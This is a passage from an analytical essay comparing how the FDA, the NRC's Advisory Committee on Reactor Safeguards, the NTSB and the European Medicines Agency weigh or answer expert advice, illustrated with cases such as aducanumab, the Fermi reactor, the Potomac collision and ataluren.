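One year after the vote, the FDA appears stricter than its panels about as often as Zhang and colleagues found. Most of that apparent strictness was delay, because nearly all the drugs with a favourable vote eventually reached the market. Companies whose drugs had lost a vote came back with more data, and the FDA approved a third of those drugs. The median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

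The later totals are slightly smaller because Daval and colleagues dropped eight votes that a second panel on the same drug had superseded. They counted each drug's session as a separate meeting, treated a panel as favourable if it voted for any use of the drug, and left out ties. Such choices can shift the result by a few percentage points. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members* gives 85% agreement for 2017 to 2021, using a twelve-month limit.

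Zhang told RAPS, for *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, that the FDA departed from its panel in 13 of 27 meetings on safety actions, such as adding a warning to a drug already on sale. In 12 of those 13, it did less than the panel wanted. The FDA was thus slow both to approve new products and to restrict old ones. Zhang and colleagues suggested that institutional or reputational concerns might play a part, and an agency reluctant to reverse its decisions would behave like this.

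Agreement does not measure influence, partly because some agreement would occur by chance. In Daval and colleagues' data, panels favoured 71% of new drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78%. If officials had ignored the votes and approved drugs at that rate, they would still have matched the panel about 62% of the time, so the 88% agreement rate is less informative than it seems.

The 26 points above chance could also have several causes. The panel may have persuaded the officials, or its members may have read the staff's briefing papers and predicted the FDA's decision. Both groups study the same trials, so they would often agree even if they never met. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA might organise a committee to favour the decision it already wants. Officials who already know what they will decide can also skip the panel. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

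Agreement between the FDA and its advisory committee does not show that either was right, since misleading evidence in an application can mislead both. Wrongful refusals rarely come to light because nobody can observe how a refused drug would have performed on the market.

The figures are ambiguous evidence of capture. Craven (2023), in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*, reports a commentary by the health economist Genevieve Kanter, who read the long-run pattern as a sign that the FDA looks for reasons to approve. Kanter thought this acceptable if it reflects the public's wish for quick access to new treatments, but deeply concerning if it reflects pressure from industry. New data explain some of the late approvals, but the FDA rarely asked the panel to assess those data, which is a more specific failing. For example, a cancer panel voted to defer a decision on a new use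 of pembrolizumab until a trial had finished. The FDA waited for the results and then approved that use without reconvening the panel.

### Eteplirsen, 2016

Eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which boys' muscles waste because they lack the protein dystrophin. It suits the roughly 13% of patients whose mutations it can bypass. Its maker, Sarepta, relied mainly on a study that compared 12 boys with patients outside the trial. After about three and a half years of treatment, the boys had on average less than 1% of the normal level of dystrophin.

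In April 2016 the panel voted 7–6 that Sarepta had not shown an increase in dystrophin large enough to be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, the FDA's standard for accelerated approval. It also voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the study had not shown the drug to be effective. Dozens of patients and relatives had urged the members to support the drug.

The FDA's reviewers agreed with the majority, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, did not. She accepted that the increase in dystrophin was tiny but judged that even a little might help, and that the law allowed flexibility for a fatal disease with few treatments. Ellis Unger, the senior official whose office had reviewed the drug, appealed through the FDA's procedure for scientific disputes, arguing that eteplirsen was effectively a placebo. Commissioner Robert Califf declined to overturn Woodcock's decision, and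 the FDA approved the drug that September.

The panel had split 7–6, so Woodcock was taking a side in a close dispute, not defying a consensus. The FDA published the internal memos so outsiders could see the full disagreement, as a regulator should under deep uncertainty. It did much worse at revising the decision. The approval required results from a randomised trial by 2021, but the deadline passed without them and the drug stayed on sale. The European Medicines Agency's committee reviewed much the same evidence and recommended refusal in 2018.

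### Aducanumab, 2020–21

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, the protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two identical large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, the company found that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% compared with placebo in one trial but had not slowed it in the other.

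The panel met in November 2020. FDA clinical reviewers and Biogen had written a joint briefing document that favoured the drug, but the agency's statistician disagreed. When asked whether the successful trial alone was strong evidence that the drug worked, one member voted yes, eight voted no and two voted uncertain. When asked whether that trial could serve as the main evidence, given everything else they had seen, none voted yes, ten voted no and one voted uncertain.

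In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, with the support of Patrizia Cavazzoni, by then head of the drug centre. Officials granted accelerated approval because they judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. They had told the panel that they were not treating amyloid as a stand-in for benefit, so the members never voted on the argument that decided the case.

The FDA published a detailed reply to its advisers on aducanumab. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that Daval and colleagues found ten new drugs that the FDA had approved after negative votes between 2010 and 2021, usually with little explanation of why it disagreed. They held up the "response and rebuttal" section of the aducanumab review as a model for future cases. In effect, the FDA voluntarily took on a duty to respond for one drug.

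Three members of the panel resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later co-wrote the 2023 study of FDA votes. Within weeks the FDA narrowed the label from everyone with Alzheimer's to people with mild disease. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and a congressional investigation criticised the FDA's unusually close work with Biogen. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. The panel could not block the approval, but its nearly unanimous public vote gave insurers and critics a strong reason not to accept the FDA's decision.

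### Should panels vote at all?

Califf returned as commissioner in 2022 and came to think that panels might do better to discuss products without voting on them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he took a milder position in several interviews, saying votes can be useful but are not necessary at every meeting.

There is a good argument for this view. A yes-or-no tally leaves out most of what a panel knows. Reporters and investors also see it as a verdict, so an official who disagrees for good reasons seems to be overruling science. The panel voted 7–6 against eteplirsen, and one member changing sides would have turned "the panel rejected the drug" into "the panel backed it" without any real change in the advice.

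Most committee members disagree. The Federation interviewed 30 current and former members, and 87% gave voting the top score for importance. It also cites a survey of more than 400 members, in which 95% wanted to keep votes on benefits and risks. The survey was run by 3D Communications, a consultancy that prepares companies for such meetings. People tend to value their own vote, so the members' reasons matter more than the percentages. A vote forces each expert to commit to an answer, and it gives the committee an official position that the agency cannot paraphrase. An official who wants a particular answer can find some support for it in eight hours of discussion, but not in a 0–10 vote against it.

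Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read 990 explanations that members of the cancer committee gave for their votes between 2008 and 2022. Only 92 (9.3%) expressed any difficulty in choosing, which suggests that yes-or-no voting did not distort many members' views. One member described the decision as "51-49 in my head". The estimated rate of difficulty was 4% when the FDA asked whether it should approve the drug, about 9% when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and about 19% when it asked whether to keep or withdraw an existing approval.

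These results weaken the claim that a yes or no vote can't express members' views, though members who vote the same way without hesitation may still have different reasons. The FDA could keep the vote and supplement it, for instance by asking members how confident they are, but Greenberg and colleagues warn that numerical answers may be harder to interpret.

### Fewer meetings in 2025, and two panels in 2026

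In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency wanted to stop convening panels on individual drugs and use them for general questions, such as which outcomes a Duchenne trial should measure. Tidmarsh argued that panels on individual drugs took a great deal of work and were redundant now that the FDA was publishing its rejection letters.

Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that the FDA writes such a letter to explain a decision it has already made, while a panel gives advice beforehand. The letters also cover only refusals, but in 20 of the 25 lasting disagreements over first approvals in the 2023 study, the FDA approved the drug. Despite the doubts about voting, Califf told KFF Health News that outside views were extremely useful to staff and called the committees "an amazing system".

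Tidmarsh resigned that November, but the number of meetings had already fallen. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. KFF Health News counted seven from President Trump's inauguration to September 2025, and 22 in the same months of 2024. For 2020, Daval and colleagues counted 18 and Jefferies counted five. Daval and colleagues included meetings without a vote, while Jefferies presumably counted only panels on particular products. The totals therefore cannot be combined into one series, though each source shows a decline.

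By Jefferies' count, the FDA went against three of its seven advisory panels in 2025, compared with 16% of panels from 2020 to 2024. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Seven cases are too few to establish a change of policy, since three or more departures would happen about 9% of the time even if the chance of each had stayed at 16%. "Against" is also a crude label, since the FDA approved Blenrep in only one of the two combinations GSK had proposed, and only for patients who had already tried at least two other treatments.

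Other formats partly filled the gap. The FDA held discussions with invited experts on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause, and a council of its own senior officials reviewed drugs that held a new priority voucher. Diana Zuckerman, who runs the National Center for Health Research, attended the hormone panel and told KFF Health News that the public could not see the materials or comment on them beforehand. Critics called both expert discussions one-sided. Replacing votes with discussion is risky because a discussion is only as informative as the choice of participants, and without a vote there is no tally to show a lack of dissent.

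Panels on single products returned in 2026. Early that year, the FDA declined to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed its decision. On 18 June, an FDA panel voted 9–0 that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 50 to 64, and was also unanimous about those aged 65 and over (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). The FDA approved the vaccine on 5 August for people aged 50 and older (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *U.S. FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna*).

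Capricor's deramiocel, a cell therapy for the heart damage that Duchenne causes, comes close to a natural experiment. In 2025 an FDA official, Vinay Prasad, cancelled a planned panel on it, and the FDA rejected it without one. After the company revised its application, the FDA convened a panel, which voted 9–3 on 29 July 2026 that the data did not show substantial evidence of effectiveness (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA was due to decide by 22 August, but the second rejection became public only on 20 November.

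A study of how often the FDA agrees with its panels would count deramiocel as a vote that the FDA followed, although the agency had already reached the same decision without a vote. The FDA's explanation also went beyond the question it had put to the panel. Wu (2026) reports in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* that the agency accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of blinding (the rule that keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets the treatment) and changes to the statistical plan after the fact. Corbit (2026) reports in *A Letter That Never Arrived* that Capricor disputes the FDA's account and says it will pursue every available path for the therapy.

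## Advice that must be sought or answered: reactors and air accidents

The law gives two other American bodies a stronger role than the FDA's panels, though neither can make the regulator act. The NRC must consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) before licensing a new commercial reactor, and the Department of Transportation must answer any recommendation it receives from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

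### A private warning and the law that followed

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over regulation in 1975. According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the AEC convened its first panel of outside reactor experts in 1947 and merged it with a second panel, on reactor sites, in 1953 to form the ACRS. No statute required the AEC to consult the committee or publish its advice.

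In January 1956 a consortium led by the utility Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was to be a fast breeder, a type cooled by liquid sodium that makes more fuel than it burns. A small experimental fast reactor in Idaho had partly melted a few weeks earlier. In June the committee told the AEC that too little was known to be sure the plant could run at that site without danger to the public. The committee wanted more experiments, which the company proposed to do during construction.

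The AEC issued a conditional construction permit on 4 August 1956. It reasoned that the permit only let the company build, and that the company would have to prove the reactor safe before operating it. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray had already told Congress about the committee's letter. The AEC refused to release the letter to its congressional oversight committee unless the members kept it confidential, which infuriated the chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson. Labour unions led by the United Auto Workers challenged the permit. A federal appeals court ruled it unlawful in 1960, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961 by seven votes to two, accepting that the AEC could leave its final safety finding until the operating stage.

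Fermi started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium, and parts of two fuel assemblies melted. Nobody was hurt, and the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The accident only partly vindicates the committee, which had asked for more evidence but had not predicted that failure.

Congress had made the committee statutory long before the accident, in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which is better known for limiting the industry's liability. The act required a committee review and a public hearing for each reactor application, and it made the committee's reports public. The AEC could still overrule the committee.

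### Letters instead of votes

The Commission appoints up to 15 part-time members to the committee for four-year terms, and the members choose their own chair. Emche, Greenwald and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, counted ten members, who held about ten full meetings and 50 subcommittee meetings a year. The committee recruits for specific expertise. When it advertised a vacancy in 2026, it sought candidates with experience of how a reactor's core and other systems perform together, especially in new designs (Federal Register, 2026).

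The committee now starts its review when the NRC accepts an application, while the NRC's staff conduct their own. It identifies the features that need close attention, and the applicant explains in public meetings why the plant is safe. Once the staff finish their safety evaluation, members question them. The committee then drafts a letter to the Commission, line by line, until its members agree on the text. At a public meeting with the commissioners on 5 June 2026, its vice-chair, David Petti, called this "messy sausage making" and said it was how members reached consensus (NRC transcript, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026).

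The Commission therefore gets a reasoned argument, while an FDA official gets a vote tally and a transcript. But a consensus text can hide how far apart the members were at the start, although members who still disagree may attach their own comments. The law does not require a reply to these letters, but the NRC's top staff official customarily writes back to say which recommendations the staff accept.

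Petti told the commissioners that members of the public who listen to the meetings don't always follow the engineering but appreciate watching the committee challenge both the applicant and the staff. This is the committee's own impression, so it is weak evidence that the public sees the committee as legitimate. He also said that one applicant had marked so much of its material as proprietary that members could view it on a screen but not discuss it in the open meeting, and that the committee's letter was among the hardest they had ever written.

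### The accident the rules assumed away

The committee's most important work under deep uncertainty concerned the possibility of a reactor core melting. The AEC's 1962 siting rules assumed that a core might melt and release radioactive material into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, but that the building would hold. The rules specified the release precisely, including all the noble gases and half the iodine. Engineers had no method for estimating how likely such an accident was, but they generally agreed that the probability was extremely low, according to the NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*.

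By the mid-1960s companies were proposing much larger plants, and the committee began to doubt that the containment would survive a meltdown. It worried about the emergency core cooling system, the pumps and tanks that flood the core if a large pipe breaks. If that system failed, the molten fuel might breach the building. At the committee's prodding, the AEC set up a task force in 1966 under William Ergen, a former committee member. The task force reported the next year that a meltdown was unlikely, but conceded that the containment could fail if the emergency cooling did.

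With that concession, the containment was no longer an independent last barrier. Public safety now depended on the emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at full scale. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the break before it reached the core. The AEC issued interim standards in 1971 and held nearly two years of hearings, where some scientists from its own laboratories expressed doubts. The final standards, issued at the end of 1973, lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

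The committee reasoned well. It saw that the rules included a model for the release of radioactive material but none for what a melted core would do to the building, and it made the agency study the gap. It was less successful at slowing licensing. The AEC went on licensing large reactors throughout those seven years, and the committee itself kept concluding that individual plants could go ahead while research continued.

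### Three Mile Island and the right to an answer

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut it back. About half the core melted, but the containment held.

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. That October it recommended a stronger reactor committee that would choose its own cases instead of having to review every licence application. The committee would be able to take part in licensing hearings, raise any safety issue there, require a formal response from the agency, and initiate rulemaking.

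The NRC put the idea into its action plan. Under the heading of strengthening the committee's role, the plan called for legislation to end the committee's "compulsory jurisdiction" (*Task V.C*). The committee agreed in January 1980 that its role should be stronger. But Congress left the compulsory reviews in place, and the NRC closed the item in April 1981 by changing its own regulations.

The 90-day reply comes from that change. Under the NRC's *§ 2.809 Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee may recommend that the Commission begin writing a rule. The Commission must answer in writing within 90 days and state whether it will implement, study or defer the proposal. If it declines or defers, it must give its reasons. It publishes the recommendation together with the reply.

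This is much weaker than Kemeny's proposal. The committee can ask for a rule but cannot start a rulemaking. The Commission must explain a refusal or a deferral, but it can avoid giving reasons by promising to study the matter. Still, a commissioner who wants to quietly drop a proposal has to sign a public document about it within three months.

The committee also had influence in those years that did not depend on procedure. Although it had no vote on licences, it drafted the first numerical safety goals for American reactors, which became the basis for the NRC's later policy on how much risk a plant may impose.

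### Fewer questions for the committee

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, reversed the direction. It directed the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum needed for its statutory duties and to focus its reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The committee's web page, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, now lists only two minimum functions, reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The NRC may refer other work to the committee.

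At the June 2026 session the chair, Gregory Halnon, explained how the committee now chooses what to review. It uses a flow chart to check first whether the statute requires a review and then whether the subject has features that are "unique, novel, and noteworthy". All the members used to read a document to decide whether the committee should review it. Now one specialist reads it and makes a recommendation, and the committee can set aside five or six documents in a meeting. Halnon said the committee would probably not take up some of the subjects it had covered before the order.

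The committee also holds fewer meetings on each reactor. It used to go through an application chapter by chapter after the staff had finished. It now concentrates on whether the plant can control the heat it generates, remove that heat and keep radioactive material in. One or two meetings were enough for a small water-cooled reactor planned at Clinch River in Tennessee, which uses well-understood technology. Members argue that this focus makes their work different from that of the staff, who check compliance with the regulations point by point.

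Halnon described the committee as a "fact finding filter" and not a gate that applicants have to pass through. He said its decisions were independent but constrained by the Atomic Energy Act, the executive order and the Commission's expectations. The Act does not threaten the committee's independence. But the expectations come from the commissioners it advises, and the order comes from the President, who can dismiss commissioners and removed one in June 2025.

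Petti's account of recent applications was a good argument for continued committee review. Many requests for construction permits lacked detailed analysis, he said, so the hard questions would be left to the operating licence stage. In a few cases applicants had dropped or weakened basic design criteria without adequate justification. One established vendor had compared its physics software with 100 or 200 benchmark cases, all within 2%, while a developer of an advanced reactor had "three and a half". Petti did not think limited validation should end a project, but he wanted reviewers to ask how much harm a wrong prediction would cause and how large the safety margin was. He also wanted each permit to list the outstanding research, because the committee's members might have changed by the time the plant was ready to run.

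The Fermi permit of 1956 also let the company build first and settle the open questions later. TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming, which the committee recently reviewed, is cooled by sodium, as Fermi was. The arrangement is safer now because the committee's doubts are public, but whoever decides whether a finished plant may start is still under pressure to approve it.

The NRC went further on 17 November 2026, when it published the rule that narrows the committee's reviews. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investor newsletter that welcomes the change, reports that the committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which 85 are coming, and could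 not begin general studies without the Commission's approval. The rule also removes emergency planning outside the plant, physical security and routine radiation protection from the committee's scope.

Gayed reports that the NRC estimates the change would save only 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel per renewal, or about 7,400 hours for all 85. Ending the committee's three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research would save 73,100 hours, worth $16.1 million. At that hourly rate, a renewal review costs about $42,000 including travel, less than a large reactor earns in an hour from electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. Delay also matters little, because a plant that applies at least five years early may keep running until the NRC decides. The better argument for the change is that it leaves a small part-time committee more time for new designs.

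It is less clear whether the 90-day reply will survive in its 1981 form. The new rule amends the part of the NRC's regulations that contains it, and Gayed counts it among the duties the agency added to those Congress required.

### Who chooses the cases

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), a bill that Tennessee Republican Diana Harshbarger introduced in July, would make even the review of new reactors optional. The committee would review an application only "if the Commission specifically requests". The same condition would apply to its advice on the hazards of existing reactors and on safety standards. The committee could propose a review but not begin one, and the Commission, not the members, would choose the chair. Any letter the committee wrote about an application would still be public.

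In *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, the office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger, the bill's sponsor, argues that the 1957 law suited an agency with little expertise of its own. It argues that the NRC now has plenty, and that reviewing every application could delay the novel designs that most need the committee's attention. Emche and colleagues reached a similar view in a 2023 report from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors. They interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members and several former commissioners. All of them agreed that the committee needed to modernise, and most wanted it to concentrate on safety-related issues. The report advised Congress to end the compulsory reviews.

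House Democrats objected that the bill would limit independent review (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026). It was perhaps the most contested of six nuclear bills that a subcommittee approved that month (American Nuclear Society, *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills*, 2026). Harshbarger promised to work on the Democrats' concerns. The full Energy and Commerce Committee then sent the bill to the House floor, her office announced on 3 September (*Harshbarger's Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act Advances Through Energy and Commerce Committee*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

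After Three Mile Island, people who wanted a stronger committee also proposed ending compulsory review, so the bill's proposal to end it is not in itself an attack on independent advice. But the two proposals differ on who would choose which cases the committee reviews.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether the committee reviews a new reactor | Can it take up an issue unasked? | Must the agency reply? |
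|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 law and 1981 rule | Congress: every application | Yes | Within 90 days, on proposals for rules |
| Kemeny commission, 1979 | The committee | Yes | Yes, formally, when the committee raises a safety issue |
| NRC rule of November 2026 | Congress: every application | General studies only with the Commission's approval | Unclear |
| 2026 bill | The Commission | No | No provision |

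Under Kemeny's plan, the committee could ignore a routine application and pursue one that worried it. Under the bill, the Commission could withhold from the committee the application most likely to draw an awkward letter, and it would not have to explain why, as the FDA must for a new active ingredient. In 1956 the AEC could have used that power to avoid the Fermi letter. Ten years later, the committee would have needed the AEC's permission to raise its concern about meltdowns on its own initiative.

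The FDA sends a much smaller share of drugs to its panels than it once did, despite its duty to explain, which suggests that officials use such discretion. A better version of the bill would let either the committee or the Commission call for a review, and would require published reasons when a new design gets none. It would save nearly as much time on routine cases as the current version.

### An investigator that cannot regulate

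The NTSB began as part of the Department of Transportation in 1967, and Congress made it independent in 1975. The separation avoids a conflict of interest, since an investigator who also wrote the safety rules would sometimes have to find that those rules had caused a crash. The President nominates and the Senate confirms the board's five members, no more than three of whom may belong to one party. Its staff investigate every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines.

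After an airline crash, the board's investigators collect the wreckage, recordings and records with help from the "parties", such as the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA, which also runs air traffic control. These organisations know the equipment best and may also be at fault. The board therefore lets their engineers help establish the facts but keeps them out of the analysis, though they may submit their own proposed conclusions. The staff then draft a report. The members question the staff about it in an open meeting and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. A member who disagrees can file a statement. The board can also issue urgent recommendations before an investigation ends.

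The board's vote settles only its own account of the accident. When the board sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, the Secretary must reply within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The Secretary must give detailed reasons for any refusal and a timetable for anything the department accepts. The board then grades the response as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps the recommendation open until the board is satisfied or gives up.

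By its own count, the board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and recipients have accepted about four in five. That rate is respectable for a body that cannot compel action, but the board itself judges the responses, and a recommendation carried out decades late can still count as a success. In 1970, after two commuter trains collided in Connecticut, the board called for automatic systems that could stop a train when its driver failed to. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

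It would not be ideal for the FAA to accept every recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. The board does not have to weigh the cost of its proposals, whereas the FAA normally has to show that a major rule's benefits justify its cost. Some refusals are therefore reasonable disagreements about how much to spend on safety.

### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was on a published route that followed the river and passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even if a helicopter kept to the route's 200-foot ceiling, the gap between the two paths could be as small as 75 feet.

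The board acted quickly, publishing urgent recommendations on 11 March that the FAA close that stretch of the route to helicopters whenever the runway was in use and find them another route. It also reported from existing records that helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about twice a month. The Transportation Secretary accepted the recommendations the same day, well within the 90-day deadline.

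Since 2008 the board had also urged the FAA to require cockpit equipment called ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. In 2010 the FAA ordered most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their positions by 2020, but it did not require them to carry a receiver. It considered the receiving equipment immature, and in 2011 an industry committee advising the FAA concluded that the benefits did not yet justify a mandate. The board later estimated that ADS-B In would have warned the jet's pilots about a minute before the collision, compared with the roughly 20 seconds their existing system gave them.

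The FAA's position depended on how likely a collision was. The Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million when it assesses rules, so preventing this accident would have been worth about $900 million. A mandate costing $500 million, for example, would have paid for itself if it had a better than 55% chance of preventing one such disaster over its lifetime. Estimating that chance required judgement because there had been no recent collisions between airliners and helicopters. The best evidence available was the close calls in the FAA's own records, which the agency had not used to reassess the route.

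In January 2026 the board voted on the probable cause. It blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, for not reviewing the route or the data, for failing to act on earlier warnings, and for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. It issued dozens of new recommendations, mostly to the FAA, and again asked for ADS-B In.

By then the dispute had moved to Congress. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a bill that would require aircraft in busy airspace to carry the equipment by the end of 2031. The Pentagon withdrew its support shortly before the House voted in February 2026, and the bill narrowly missed the two-thirds majority required under the House's fast-track procedure. House leaders preferred their own bill. In the 17 years before the crash, the duty to respond had worked as written, because it requires the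 department to explain its decisions but not to change them. The board had an advantage when legislators looked for a measure to enact, because its recommendation and the FAA's reasons for not following it were already on the public record.

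## European medicines: an expert opinion that usually becomes the decision

The European Union's courts require an EU authority that departs from its scientific advisers to give reasons at least as scientific as theirs, which makes a formally advisory opinion on a medicine very hard to reject. The US Transportation Secretary must also give reasons for refusing a recommendation from accident investigators, but the law sets no standard for how good those reasons must be.

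The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the whole EU, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to authorise them. *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) assigns the drafting of the agency's opinion to its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use. Companies must use this central route for several classes of drug, including new treatments for cancer and neurodegenerative diseases.

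### Seventeen votes out of 32

Each of the 27 member states appoints one member to the committee for a renewable three-year term, usually a scientist from its own medicines authority. The committee may co-opt up to five more members with skills it lacks. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can send members who speak but do not vote. Governments may not give members instructions that conflict with their committee tasks. Because 27 governments choose separately, a single minister has little chance of swaying the committee through appointments.

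EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) describes how the committee assesses an application. A member called the rapporteur leads the assessment with a team of experts, and a co-rapporteur writes a critique or a separate full report. The committee can also consult a standing group of outside specialists. Only the rapporteurs should meet the company during the assessment, and they must share the minutes. The committee sends the company questions on day 120 and often again on day 180, and the clock stops while the company answers. The opinion is due by day 210.

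Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a favourable opinion needs votes from more than half of all members entitled to vote, not just those present, which means 17 of 32 when every seat is filled. The quorum is two thirds, or 22, including proxies. If only 22 members took part and voted 16–6 for a drug, the opinion would be negative. Members must vote yes or no unless a conflict of interest excludes them.

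Members who disagree must put their reasons in writing, and EMA publishes those reasons with the members' names. Publishing them matters more than it would at the FDA because the committee deliberates in private.

A company that disagrees with the opinion can ask for a re-examination. It has 15 days to make the request and 60 days to send its arguments, and the committee then has 60 days to reconsider, according to the legal text quoted in older EMA guidance. New rapporteurs lead the re-examination, but mostly the same committee members vote. The committee may consider only the points the company raises and only data that existed when it gave its first opinion. The company can therefore propose a narrower use or submit a new analysis of existing data, but it cannot add results from a new trial.

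### Reasons at the same scientific level

The Commission turns the opinion into a draft decision. If the draft departs from the opinion, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation. It then consults a committee of officials from the member states, who vote by qualified majority, meaning 55% of states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If the committee does not reach that majority for or against, the draft goes to an appeal committee. If the appeal committee also fails to reach one, the Commission may decide alone. This stage usually takes 67 days.

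The courts developed the rule on reasons in a case about animal feed. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used to make farm animals grow faster. It feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. Pfizer, its only producer, sued, and on 11 September 2002 the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected all the company's claims (UNEP, 2002).

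Pfizer lost, but the judgment also constrained the authorities. The Court held that they may disregard a scientific opinion only if they give reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. The Council had met that standard by citing other expert reports and parts of the committee's own analysis. The judges reviewed only whether the Council had departed from the advice arbitrarily, not who was right about resistance. They left the final decision with the institutions on democratic grounds, because scientific advisers have expertise but no political responsibility.

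That November the same court decided *Artegodan*, a case about appetite suppressants that set requirements for the medicines committee itself. The committee had accepted the drugs in 1996 but turned against them in 1999, and the Commission then ordered their withdrawal. The evidence had not changed, but the committee now wanted proof of long-term weight loss. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free archive of case law, the law allowed revocation only if a drug was harmful, ineffective or not of its declared composition. The Court held that a stricter standard without new data was not enough to justify withdrawal, and annulled the Commission's decisions.

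It added that an opinion must show an intelligible link between the evidence and the conclusion, and that a legal flaw in the opinion also makes the Commission's decision unlawful. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 on the ground that the Commission had lacked the power to order the withdrawals, so it did not rule on this reasoning.

The Commission has no drug reviewers of its own. To give reasons as scientific as the committee's, it would have to find other experts who disagree with the committee. It could not rely on cost or politics, because the law lists the permitted grounds for refusal. In May 2012 it refused Orphacol, a treatment for rare inherited liver disorders, despite a favourable opinion. The General Court annulled the refusal in July 2013, and the Commission authorised the drug that September. Sending an opinion back with a question is much safer than refusing, and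 the Commission did this in both recent cases below.

| Drug | Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataluren | 14 September 2023 | Opinion on renewal | Negative |
| | 25 January 2024 | Re-examination | Negative |
| | 24 May 2024 | Commission's request to the committee | Assessment reopened |
| | 27 June 2024 | New opinion | Negative, by consensus |
| | 14–17 October 2024 | Second re-examination | Negative, by consensus |
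| | 28 March 2025 | Commission's decision | Authorisation not renewed |
| Lecanemab | 25 July 2024 | Opinion on first application | Negative |
| | 14 November 2024 | Re-examination | Positive, for a narrower group |
| | 27 February 2025 | Reply to the Commission's questions | Opinion unchanged |
| | 7 April 2025 | Member states' appeal committee | No qualified majority either way |
| | 15 April 2025 | Commission's decision | Authorised |

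### Ataluren: four negative opinions

Ataluren, sold as Translarna, is meant to help boys whose Duchenne muscular dystrophy is caused by a mutation that makes cells stop building dystrophin too early. The committee recommended against authorising it in January 2014 but changed its mind on re-examination. The Commission authorised it that July on condition that its maker, PTC Therapeutics, ran further trials.

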